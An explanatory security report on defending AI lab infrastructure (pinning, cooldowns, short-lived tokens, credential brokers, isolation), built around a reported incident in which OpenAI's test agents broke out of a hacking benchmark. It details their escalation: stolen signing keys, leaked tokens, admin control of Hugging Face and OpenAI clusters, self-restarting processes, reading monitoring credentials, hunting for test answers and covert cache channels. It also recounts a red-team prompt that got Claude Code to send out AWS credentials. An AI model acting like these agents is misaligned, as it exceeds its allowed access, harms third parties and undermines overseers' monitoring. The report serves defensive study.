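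OpenAI had already sped up work on supply-chain defences after an attack in March on Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. One defence was a setting that makes computers refuse very new packages. It would have blocked the download, but six weeks later OpenAI was still rolling it out and the two computers didn't have it.

Replacing credentials is also easy to get wrong. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the monitoring-software company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken on 11 May, but missed one. An attacker used it to copy all the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company then froze non-critical code changes for over a week, audited 280 connected applications and scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering.

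### Pins, checksums and review

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a package instead of the newest. LiteLLM's official server image pinned its dependencies, and its users escaped the attack. Pinning is most useful when it also covers indirect dependencies, which developers usually record in a lock file. However, pinned packages stay at the same version until somebody updates them, and old versions accumulate known flaws. Lock files can also be long, and Willison's ran to 519 lines for just two packages and their dependencies.

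If a program's dependencies aren't pinned to specific versions, reviewing it reveals little about what it will run next month. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script named a dependency but no version. There was nothing malicious to find at review time, but an attacker could later publish a harmful version of the dependency, and the script would install it on its next run. Pinning the dependency would have prevented this with almost no effort from the script's author.

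A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do. Recording checksums along with a version number protects against files added to that version later. Until July 2026, PyPI let publishers add files to old releases, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added malware to a version that people had pinned years before. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Tools generate checksums automatically, so using them takes little effort, but they only show that a file is the one somebody recorded earlier. A lock file created during the LiteLLM attack could have listed a malicious version with a correct checksum.

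Internal review can catch malicious code that checksums can't. Linux distributions have long had maintainers check new software before users can install it. A lab that did the same for every dependency would need many staff, and researchers would have to wait for their approval. Automated scanners are cheaper, but Datadog, which makes one, says they find malware only when their rules cover the signs a particular attacker leaves. Reviewers also need to examine the file that workloads will install, because in LiteLLM's case the public source code was clean.

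### Building without network access

Engineers can also separate downloading packages from running them. One step fetches the pinned packages and checks them without running any of their code. A second step, with no internet connection and only the credentials it needs, installs and runs them. Both pieces of malware sent what they stole over the internet, so they could not have sent it from the second step.

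As with prebuilt images, researchers must know in advance what they need, and packages that download extra files during installation will fail to install. Cutting off the internet also doesn't protect the cluster. The LiteLLM malware tried to take over Kubernetes through internal connections, which many workloads have although few need them. If the finished program later runs with internet access, any malware in it can send data out.

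### Waiting before accepting new releases

A waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, makes an installer ignore any version published within the last few days. This gives others time to find malware before the lab installs it. Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks, eight of which gave attackers less than a week to reach victims. Datadog reports that the malicious Axios versions were available for about three hours, so even a 12-hour wait would have blocked them.

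Most major installers for Python and JavaScript now offer a setting that delays the installation of new releases, but it has at least fourteen names, and a lab has to configure it for every tool on every machine. A lab might do better to enforce the wait on its package proxy. The community-run Ruby package server gem.coop offers a version of this, with an address that holds back new releases for 48 hours.

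*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on other people installing malware first and getting hacked. That is partly right, since a victim's crashing computer exposed the LiteLLM attack. But outside researchers also scan new packages and report malware to PyPI without needing a victim first. A more practical worry is that attackers will adapt, and Datadog expects that patient ones may delay their malware until the cooldown ends.

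A waiting period also delays good releases, but it can keep out malicious ones. Suppose a lab used LiteLLM as a gateway to models and installed each update as soon as its rules allowed. The first malicious version appeared on 24 March, so under a seven-day wait the lab could not have installed it before 31 March, long after PyPI had removed it.

In April, LiteLLM had a serious flaw of its own, which let anyone who could reach the gateway, without logging in, query the database that holds its keys to model providers. Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, dates the fix to 19 April. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that the developers released the fix before announcing the flaw so that users would have a remedy when they heard. The announcement appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page on 20 April and, four days later, reached the global database that update tools rely on. Clark (2026),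 in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attack early on 26 April, about 36 hours after the announcement reached that database.

| The lab's rule | Malicious version of 24 March | Fix of 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | Installed if the lab updated before PyPI removed it | Available on 19 April |
| Three days | Blocked | Available on 22 April |
| Seven days | Blocked | Available on 26 April, the day attacks began |
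| Seven days, except for announced security fixes | Blocked | Available on 24 April, when the alert reached update tools |

With a seven-day wait and no exceptions, the lab might still have been running the flawed version when the attacks started. A three-day wait would also have blocked the malicious version and would have allowed the fix four days earlier, though a longer wait would catch malware that takes more time to discover. Update tools such as Dependabot already skip the wait for security fixes, but only once the vulnerability has been announced. Somebody should therefore also follow the security notices for the few services whose failure would be most damaging, which in a research environment include the model gateway.

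Exceptions to the waiting period can also let malicious releases through. Some installers let users exempt packages they trust, but LiteLLM and TanStack were trusted packages when attackers compromised them. Cargo, the installer for the Rust language, is testing a safer approach. A user who needs a new release early names that exact version, Cargo records the choice in the lock file, and the next release still has to wait.

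## Credentials stored inside workloads

The malware in the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks searched for credentials because the machines it reached usually store them. A research job reads data, saves results and installs packages, and most of the services it uses to do so require a credential.

### Where credentials sit, and why

Research jobs run unattended for hours or weeks. If a node fails at night, Kubernetes restarts the job on another one, and the new copy has to authenticate without anyone logging in. Many jobs also outlast the short-lived tokens that people use. The easy solution is to store a long-lived credential where the job can read it.

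Credentials inside workloads are often stored in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts and passes on to the programs it launches. Many libraries look there for a key automatically, so a researcher only has to set it once. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that environment variables have no access control, no record of who has read them and no expiry date. Delinea sells access-management software, but its description is accurate. An agent that can run commands in a container can usually list the environment variables there.

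Programs also save credentials in configuration files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files that hold logins for cloud accounts, Kubernetes clusters, container registries and package repositories. It warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose these credentials. The security company Aikido (2026) found that, until a fix in 2026, Hugging Face's Python library saved login tokens in files that other users of the same machine could often read.

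An engineer may copy a key into a container image while building it, and anyone who can download the image can then extract the key. Researchers also paste keys into notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results, and later share the notebooks to show those results. By default, Kubernetes also puts a token for the cluster into every container, including those that never contact the cluster. The LiteLLM malware looked for this token.

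### One credential for many workloads at OpenAI

OpenAI designed many of its research workloads to use the same credential to install packages from Artifactory. Such a design is convenient because an engineer sets the credential once, every new container can install packages immediately, and nobody has to build a system to issue and track thousands of separate logins.

On 26 June, agents taking the *ExploitGym* test used this credential to gain administrator access. A flaw in how Artifactory renews tokens let a caller with only the shared credential obtain an administrator's token. The agents created their first administrator account 13 minutes later and a second nine minutes after that. Those accounts did not depend on the shared credential, so replacing it would not have locked the agents out.

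Any agent holding the shared credential could have used the same flaw. Delinea adds that when machines share a credential, the logs don't show which machine used it.

OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but on 9 July agents obtained new tokens from the rebuilt server without logging in. The agents later failed to use these tokens to gain administrator rights. The tokens were valid for a year, which may have been the default lifetime. JFrog's *Recommended Configurations* gives the default as one year, although JFrog's *Access Tokens* gives it as one hour. A lab that removes stored credentials from its workloads should also check which services will issue new ones without a login.

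### Credentials that strangers had left in public

With internet access, the agents could also use credentials that other people had published by mistake. They had already used six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May. On 9 July, agents found a login for someone's storage account in a public archive of pasted text, and they kept files in that account until 13 July. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in one public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, then posted the tokens on the agents' message board.

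Write access mattered because anyone can download public data from Hugging Face, but only an account holder can upload it. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in the servers that process uploads, and the agents then broke in and obtained more credentials from Hugging Face's own systems. Only the owners of the 14 tokens or Hugging Face could revoke them, so OpenAI could not have done so even if it had known about them.

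Many other tokens were available. Before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Truffle Security had started scanning every public dataset on Hugging Face with TruffleHog, its tool for finding secrets. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the team copied about 815,000 dataset repositories, converted 187 million files into searchable text and tested the credentials it found against the services that had issued them. It found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The true number is probably higher, because only about 670,000 of the repositories finished scanning without problems.

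The working credentials included 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. Of the tokens Truffle Security could trace, about 700 had first leaked elsewhere, and the datasets' creators had unknowingly collected them along with public code and web pages. The owners had published the other 63 themselves. The scan also found corporate upload tokens in datasets from a data-labelling company and from researchers at two AI labs.

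Once a key is in a popular dataset, other people copy it into new datasets. Truffle Security found 44% of the working credentials in more than one dataset, and one key in 1,131 datasets. Nobody can recall all those copies, so the owner has to cancel the key. Hugging Face scans uploads with the same tool and emails the author when it finds a working secret, but it automatically cancels only its own tokens, and only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. Ayrey writes that many authors never act on the warnings.

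### What AI companies leak

The most recent study of AI companies themselves is the *Exposure Report*, which the cloud security company Wiz published in November 2025. It covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz found working secrets from 65% of these companies.

Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners tend to miss, such as the full history of each code repository, deleted copies of repositories and the logs of automated jobs. It also searched the personal accounts of employees and contributors, and looked for types of key that AI services use and older scanners don't recognise. One company had a leak despite having no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. The largest company without a leak had 60 public repositories, which suggests that good practice matters more than size.

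A token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company that Wiz did not name. Keys belonging to the company's employees exposed training data for many private models. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, leaked keys in program files, notebooks and configuration files. It fixed the problem promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies did not arrive or got no answer.

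The 65% figure is a good guide to how common leaks are but a poor guide to how serious they are, because it counts a company as leaking whether the key came from an employee's side project or gave access to the company's private models. It is also hard to say whether the problem is improving, because earlier studies searched different places. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Lasso found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in November 2023, and that 655 users' tokens had write access. Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face in general, so Truffle Security's lower count in datasets is not evidence of a decline.

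GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code changes on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from the year before. Code changes rose 43%, so there were about 6% fewer secrets per change. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 81% more leaked secrets for AI services than in 2024, and that changes written with an AI assistant's help were twice as likely to contain a secret.

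Leaked credentials also last a long time. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). If each credential had expired after a day, a collection of old leaks would have been nearly useless to OpenAI's agents.

### A token for each job

Kubernetes used to give each service account, an identity for programs, a token with no expiry date. *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), the Kubernetes design document for a replacement, explains that a stolen token worked for as long as the account existed, and that any service that received a token could use it to pose as the sender to other services.

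Under the new design, when a job starts on a node, software on the node requests a token from the cluster's central server. The server returns a signed token that names the account, the job and the service that should accept it, and that expires after an hour by default. The node writes the token to a file in the job's container. The program reads the file and sends the token with its request, and the receiving service checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token names it as the recipient. The node starts trying to replace the token after 80% of its lifetime. When the job ends, the token stops working, even if it has not expired.

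A program can also exchange a token like this for short-lived credentials from a cloud provider, much as METR's token broker does with a researcher's login.

### A worked example with 10,000 jobs

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 jobs that all need a storage service. It can give every job the same token, valid for a year, or give each job its own one-hour token and renew it as Kubernetes does. If each job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking its token, for example through a log file or a malicious package, the chance that at least one job leaks is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, in both cases.

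A stolen one-year token stays valid about 7,300 times as long, on average, as a stolen one-hour token. The one-year token has six months left on average if it leaks at a random moment. The one-hour token is replaced after 48 minutes, so the copy in the job's file always has between 12 and 60 minutes left, or 36 on average.

| | One-year token shared by all jobs | One-hour token for each job |
|---|---|---|
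| Average time a stolen copy works | Six months, unless someone revokes it | 36 minutes |
| What the thief can reach | Everything that any of the 10,000 jobs needs | What one job needs |
| Jobs that lose access if the lab revokes the token | 10,000 | 1 |
| What the storage logs show | That one of 10,000 jobs made the request | Which job made the request |
| Tokens the lab has to issue | One a year | About 300,000 a day, or 3.5 a second |
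| Effect if the server that issues tokens fails | None until the token expires | The first jobs lose access after 12 minutes, half after 36 minutes and all after an hour |

Issuing 3.5 tokens a second is a light load for a server. The bigger problem is that all 10,000 jobs now depend on that server, so a long outage would stop work that could have continued with a yearly token.

The 36 minutes apply only to a token that somebody copies and uses elsewhere. Malware or an agent inside the job can read each new token as it arrives, so it keeps its access until the job ends. The table's entry on what a thief can reach also holds only if the lab has worked out what each job needs. If all 10,000 tokens carry the same broad permissions, a thief can reach as much as before, but for less time. Even a short time can be enough, as OpenAI's agents needed only 13 minutes to turn an administrator's token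 into a permanent account.

Short token lifetimes don't protect against someone who has the key that signs the tokens. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole Artifactory's signing key, which let them create administrator tokens whenever they wanted. According to JFrog, replacing that key cancels every token the server has issued. This makes it the right response to a theft, but it also interrupts everyone's work.

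### When tokens expire during a long run

A training run that lasts 30 days would go through 900 of these hourly tokens. A program that reads its token only once, at the start, would work for an hour and then fail the next time it tried to save its progress. The job might lose everything it had computed since the last save, while expensive processors stood idle. Nobody can normally change a running program's environment variables from outside, so a job that reads its token from one needs either a long-lived token or a restart.

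Kubernetes' developers knew that many programs relied on tokens that never expired, and they asked cluster administrators to update those programs. As a compromise, the server gives each token a stated lifetime of about an hour, so that well-written programs renew it on time, but by default accepts it for up to a year. The server records each late use so that engineers can find the programs that need fixing.

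This kept old programs running but removed much of the protection. Trend Micro warns that under the default setting a stolen token could remain valid for a long time, and advises administrators to turn the extension off. Since a token still stops working when its job ends, the extension matters much more for a training run of several months than for a ten-minute test. Some old programs still fail when the extra year runs out, and Alibaba Cloud's *Resolve ServiceAccount token expiration issues in Kubernetes 1.22+*, updated in February 2026, explains how to deal with the resulting login errors.

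JFrog advises giving Artifactory tokens the shortest lifetime that still lets a job finish. By default, though, administrators cannot revoke a token that lasts less than six hours. Making every token revocable would slow the server down, because it would have to check them continually. If a five-hour token leaks, the lab may therefore have to wait for it to expire or replace the signing key. A lab could instead issue very short tokens that jobs can renew, but the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in June was in the renewal service. Installing packages usually takes minutes, so for that purpose a lab can issue one-hour Artifactory tokens with renewal turned off.

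### An agent that hands over a credential

An agent can still read a short-lived token in a workload and send it elsewhere. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher used an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to trick an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a harmful prompt. Most of the prompt was routine setup steps, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

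The result shows a gap in the defences that depend on the model, but it comes from one well-written prompt, so it does not show how often such tricks succeed. Anthropic trains its models to resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, and on one benchmark of such attacks, only about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. Here the instructions came from the user, whose wishes the model is supposed to follow, so a system watching for suspicious instructions had nothing to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same with that script.

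Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials folder out of Claude's reach. When staff later shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store, and they never enter the virtual machine where Claude's code runs. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen to share. It receives a token that works only for that session, has reduced permissions, and can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login. Code inside the virtual machine could not have opened the credentials file from the February exercise unless the user had shared its folder.

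### Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

Some work requires an agent to use a service that demands a credential. A credential broker makes this possible without giving the agent the credential. It is a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, and a request passes through it in four steps:

1. The agent sends its request without a credential.
2. The broker checks whether its rules allow that request.
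3. If they do, the broker adds the credential, forwards the request to the service and records it in a log.
4. The service replies, and the broker passes the reply back to the agent.

Docker's sandbox product keeps only a placeholder credential inside the sandbox. A proxy on the host machine supplies the real one when a request matches a service that the administrator has set up.

Anthropic adopted the idea for Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the credentials and the code Claude wrote originally ran in the same container. An attacker who persuaded Claude to read its own environment could steal the tokens and use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but decided that this would mean guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and that such guesses become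 less reliable as models improve. It now keeps the login tokens for outside tools in a vault. Claude calls a tool through a proxy, which uses a token tied to the session to fetch the right credential and contact the service.

A broker takes work to set up. Most traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so a proxy in the middle cannot add a credential to it. The lab can have the proxy decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but then every container has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs ignore proxy settings. Engineers can instead build a tool for each service that makes the request from outside the sandbox. That is manageable for a hacking test that needs only a model API, but much harder for a research cluster whose jobs use dozens of services.

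Keeping a credential in a broker hides it from the agent but does not by itself limit what the agent can do with it. If OpenAI had put a broker in front of Artifactory that added the shared credential to every request, an agent could still have contacted the renewal service and received the administrator's token in the reply. A broker that added the credential only to package downloads would probably have stopped that attack. The broker's rules for approving requests therefore matter as much as where the credential is stored.

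Brokers are also attractive targets because they hold many credentials in one place. Anthropic's guide names LiteLLM as one program that can act as a broker, and the LiteLLM flaw that attackers began exploiting in April exposed its stored keys. A lab can limit the damage by running a separate broker for each group of workloads and giving each broker only the keys its group needs.

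## Shared cloud services and shared identities

Programs in a cloud get permissions from the machine and cluster they run on as well as from stored keys, so a workload without any stored keys can still have far-reaching permissions. Workloads on the same machine or cluster often share the permissions that come from it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used shared permissions to gain administrator rights over clusters at Hugging Face and, a week later, over one of OpenAI's own.

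### How programs get permissions in a cloud

Cloud providers let engineers attach a role to a virtual machine, for example one that allows reading a certain storage folder. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for the role from a metadata service, a web address that only the machine itself can reach, and request new ones before the old ones expire. Nobody has to copy a key onto the machine or remember to replace it.

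The metadata service can identify which machine a request came from, but not which program sent it. This causes no trouble when a machine runs a single application. But a Kubernetes node runs containers for many workloads, and unless an engineer has blocked the route, any of them may be able to get the node's credentials. These usually carry permissions that no single container needs, since the node has to join the cluster and fetch images for everything it runs. Hatagale observes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that containers usually have access to the metadata service by default, not because someone chose to allow it. Engineers can close the route with a network rule, or with a setting that stops the service's replies before they reach a container.

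Within the cluster, a container acts under a service account, and Kubernetes rules set what each account may do. Each rule names actions, such as reading or creating, and the types of object they apply to. It covers either the whole cluster or one namespace, a named division of the cluster that engineers often assign to a team. A few permissions grant more than their names suggest. An account that may create containers can give them high privileges unless an admission policy, a set of checks that every new object must pass, prevents this. An account that may request tokens for other accounts can act as any of them.

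Passwords and keys for other systems usually sit in a secret store. Kubernetes has a built-in one, and cloud providers sell others. Workloads use their identities to read the secrets they need, so nobody has to put keys into images or code. But one Kubernetes secret can hold many keys, and any account with permission to read it gets all of them. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains that encrypting the store protects against a stolen disk but not a stolen identity, because the Kubernetes server decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it.

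Organisations with many clusters often add an access broker, a service that gives staff a single way into all of them. Giant Swarm's *Give agents multi-cluster access* describes a single address and login for a customer who does not want a separate connection for each cluster. Brokers differ in whose permissions apply. One Google Cloud service for connecting clusters admits users only after a cluster's administrator has authorised them, and the administrator can withdraw the authorisation. Hugging Face had instead given its broker administrator rights on every cluster, which saves maintaining user rules on each one.

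### Why teams share machines and permissions

GPUs, the chips that train and run models, cost too much to leave idle. Suppose a lab has ten teams, and each needs 100 GPUs on a random half of all days and none on the others. If every team has its own cluster, the lab must buy 1,000 GPUs, and on average half of them sit idle. A shared cluster of 700 GPUs would meet every team's needs on about 95% of days, and about 70% of its GPUs would be busy on average. Real teams often share deadlines, which reduces the saving, but few labs would willingly give it up.

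Teams can share machines without sharing permissions. Kubernetes can run ten teams' jobs on the same nodes under ten accounts, but somebody then has to maintain ten sets of rules and find the missing permission whenever a job fails for lack of one. One account with every permission that any team needs takes far less work, and so does one broker credential for all clusters.

Other permissions come with the cluster's own components. Storage drivers, for example, attach disks to containers on every node, so they need permissions that apply to everybody's workloads. Engineers tend to check the permissions of the jobs they write more closely than those of the components they install to support them.

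An attacker can use such permissions quickly. *Breached in 86 seconds*, by Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026), reconstructs an attack on a cluster in Microsoft's cloud that began with a malicious package in a container serving a model. Identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attacker did not use a known software flaw or break out of the container. People cannot respond in 86 seconds, so the damage from such an attack depends mostly on what the container was already allowed to do.

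### From one worker to several clusters at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's technical timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. By the time they entered, they had internet access through OpenAI's package proxy and write access to Hugging Face through exposed tokens.

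Hugging Face processes the datasets that users upload, partly so that others can preview them. Containers called workers do this in a production cluster. The agents had no network route into that cluster, but the workers read whatever people uploaded. On 11 July, a specially made dataset caused a worker to return its environment variables, which included cloud keys and a database password. The agents first ran their own code there later, at 16:07 UTC, using a different flaw.

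The agents had already tried to make a worker fetch the node's credentials from the metadata service, but the dataset software blocked the attempt because its allowlist covered only Hugging Face addresses. Once the agents could run code in a worker, their requests bypassed that software, and no other rule blocked them. According to trackr.live, the agents then used the node's credentials to present themselves to the cluster as the node.

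That identity had fairly narrow permissions. OpenAI reports that one agent using it could read details of the node and the worker on it, but the cluster refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets. But nodes can also request tokens for their containers, and another agent used this to get 24-hour tokens for the storage driver's account. That account could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no admission policy rejected highly privileged ones. The agent started a container with access to a node's entire disk and used it to gain root, meaning full control of the node. The agents eventually controlled eleven nodes and ran programs on them that restarted themselves when anyone deleted the containers.

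The agents used those rights to read the cluster's secrets, one of which held 136 keys. Delinea, quoting the timeline, and Tailscale, whose product used one of the keys, both repeat this figure. Hugging Face traced everything the agents did afterwards, on that day and the next, to this read.

Tailscale makes software for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let approved machines communicate as if they were on one internal network. The stolen Tailscale key was reusable and meant for automated testing machines. The agents used it to add machines to Hugging Face's network 181 times. This got them past the network restrictions around the company's source code, and they downloaded four private repositories. They also had keys to the company's Slack. According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public records,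 agents searched the Slack for information about the test they were taking.

The same secret held the access broker's credential. Hugging Face had used a single credential across its clusters and given it full administrator rights. The broker listed about 54 clusters as destinations, according to OpenAI. By Hugging Face's account, the agents had administrator rights on two clusters within one second and reached most of the clusters that accepted the credential. OpenAI reports only administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged container in another. Hugging Face is probably the better authority on access to its own clusters. Either way, the agents had administrative and host-level access across several clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran code in a worker.

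The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, as they had taken Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Delinea writes that Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI's report describes a more serious use, in which an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file of test material from a user's account.

Limiting which services accept a token would not have helped, because whoever holds the signing key can create a token for any service. A safer design keeps the key in a separate service that signs tokens but never releases the key. trackr.live adds that this service must also check what each token would permit. Otherwise an attacker who controls a program allowed to request signatures can get any token signed without stealing the key.

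Delinea concludes that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control after they got in, because they kept finding credentials that the systems were built to accept. trackr.live adds that a permission broader than its task is still a security flaw, even if every check works as configured.

### What stopped the agents, and what Hugging Face changed

The agents did little damage compared with what their access allowed. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names suggest test material. They were looking for answers to a hacking test, but an attacker who wanted to sell or destroy data would have had the same access.

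Some permission checks did stop the agents. Hatagale reports that the cloud provider's permission system denied every real change they tried to make there, and that their destructive commands were trial runs that could not take effect. An agent also modified a private code repository, proposed merging the change and triggered an automated job that contacted an outside address. The change was never released, and a rule on what such jobs may execute blocked tampering with the build scripts. These checks worked because they applied to the action itself, regardless of who requested it.

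In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had closed the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the affected nodes, replaced the stolen credentials and introduced stricter admission controls. Its monitoring had connected the signs of the attack but had not raised the alert's severity or called the on-call staff. 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

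Hugging Face also blocked all containers from reaching the metadata service. Delinea calls this the most effective single way to break the chain and notes that it requires only a configuration change. It would have stopped workers from using the service to get the node's identity, but there may have been a route that didn't need that identity. OpenAI writes that an agent read the broker's credential with a worker's own service-account token. Agents could have used both routes, since many were working at once. If a worker's account could read that credential, blocking the metadata service would not have protected the other clusters.

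Hatagale recommends a separate credential with minimal permissions for each cluster. For about 54 clusters, that means issuing and replacing about 54 credentials instead of one. Storage matters just as much, because if all of them had been in the secret that held the 136 keys, one read would still have exposed every cluster. Each cluster should therefore hold only its own credential, and the broker's credential should be stored where ordinary workloads can't read it.

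Tailscale suggests two ways to avoid storing long-lived keys. A vault can issue temporary credentials without revealing the permanent ones behind them, or a proxy can add credentials to requests, as the credential brokers described earlier do. Tailscale has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such a proxy, but it acknowledges that few customers have adopted either method. According to the company, vaults that issue temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and proxies are so new that most of its customers have not looked at them.

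### The cluster under OpenAI's package server

The events of 19 July at OpenAI were separate from the breach of Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. In one test run, agents learned that the underlying machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw. They adapted a public exploit for it, escaped from an Artifactory container and gained root on the node. In another run, agents running on a different model had used key material left in Artifactory's cache to regain administrator rights over it.

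The agents used those rights to reach the managed Kubernetes service in OpenAI's cloud, where they became administrators of the cluster and created a privileged container with access to a node's disk. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's secret-management service, its cloud identity service and the system that builds and tests the container service's software. They used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

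According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets were read at 14:43 UTC, over an hour before agents gained root on the node. The 12:03 alert that started the response was about unusual requests by cloud roles belonging to Artifactory. This suggests that the package server's cloud identity, or credentials stored near it, gave access to the secrets without any need to break out of the container. A server that downloads packages does not need the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI found no sign that customer data was affected, but a thief with those credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect the theft.

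The agents also used the stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI believes these may have exposed a limited part of its container service. Although the lab had spent years restricting outgoing connections, a stolen cloud identity was enough to allow incoming ones. OpenAI later added controls that prevent anyone from creating public load balancers in this environment.

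Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed six containers or groups of containers and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI then started rebuilding the cluster, Kubernetes environment, database and storage systems.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) regards these events as an ordinary design failure, since every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. Browser makers, in contrast, have long assumed that their sandboxes will fail, and they limit what an attacker can reach next. The criticism is largely fair. The agents did find unknown flaws in Artifactory, which few designers expect a test subject to do, but the kernel flaw was public and the secrets were readable because of permissions people had granted. SANS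 Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that exposed service credentials made most of the attack on Hugging Face possible, and that the new element was the model's speed.

### Ways to divide an environment

Labs can limit such damage by dividing the environment, but stronger divisions tend to leave more capacity idle and need more upkeep. The table assumes that an attacker or agent has taken over one workload and broken out of its container. The entries for idle capacity and upkeep are rough judgements for a lab with many GPUs.

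| Division | What the takeover exposes | Idle capacity | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces in one cluster | Every container on the same node, and whatever their accounts may do elsewhere in the cluster | None, because all teams use the same machines | Low, with one cluster to maintain and rules for each namespace |
| A virtual machine for each workload | That workload's data and permissions, unless the attacker also breaks out of the virtual machine | Little, mainly extra memory and slower starts | Moderate, because GPUs and some software need special setup |
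| Separate clusters | One cluster, and anything its credentials open in others | High if each cluster has its own GPUs | High, with upgrades, monitoring and logins for each cluster |
| Separate cloud accounts | Resources in one account, and others that trust it or whose keys it holds | High if each account reserves its own GPUs | High, with separate permissions and networks for each account |
| Separate hardware | One group of machines, and any services connected to it | Highest, because machines cannot move to busier teams | Highest, because the lab also has to buy and run spare machines |

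Namespaces organise permissions well and prevent many accidents. But at Hugging Face, the storage driver's account worked across the whole cluster, and an agent with root on a node could ignore namespaces on that node. A lab that relies on namespaces for containment has to check the permissions of every component that runs on all nodes, and those components change with each upgrade.

Virtual machines did better in July. The agent that gained root in the virtual machine containing its test still could not reach the internet directly. Agents also took over a container on the cloud platform Modal, where a customer was hosting an open test server. Modal reported that its platform and the isolation between customers were intact. The agents could still use the customer's container to attack Hugging Face, because isolation does not limit what a captured workload is allowed to contact. Virtual machines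 also have flaws, as OpenAI's later tests showed, and they do not protect a service that every workload can reach.

Hugging Face already had separate clusters, including one for sandboxes, but the separation gave little protection because one credential opened nearly all of them. An agent created a privileged container in the sandbox cluster as well. Separating cloud accounts can fail in the same way. The agents collected keys for several of Hugging Face's cloud environments from its workers and secret stores, and a boundary between accounts cannot stop anyone who has a valid key for each.

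Separate hardware removes the channels that depend on sharing a physical machine, such as the processor-cache messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in later tests. Most labs can justify the expense only for a few workloads, and it achieves little if those machines use the same identity provider and secret store as the rest. iximiuz Labs, which teaches container technology, sees no single fix for attacks like these and recommends applying the old methods more thoroughly, including limiting the damage from any one breach.

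Separating identities is therefore the first step, and it leaves no GPUs idle. A lab can give each job its own account, block access to the metadata service and split up large secrets while every team keeps using the same machines. The changes take engineers' time, and researchers will run into more permission errors at first.

Shared services are also good candidates for separation. Package servers, secret stores and build systems run mostly on ordinary processors, so moving each into its own cluster or cloud account ties up few GPUs. These services also hold the permissions an intruder most wants. If OpenAI's package server had been in an account with no access to the company's secrets or identity service, the agents could still have taken over the server on 19 July, but they would have needed another way into the cluster.

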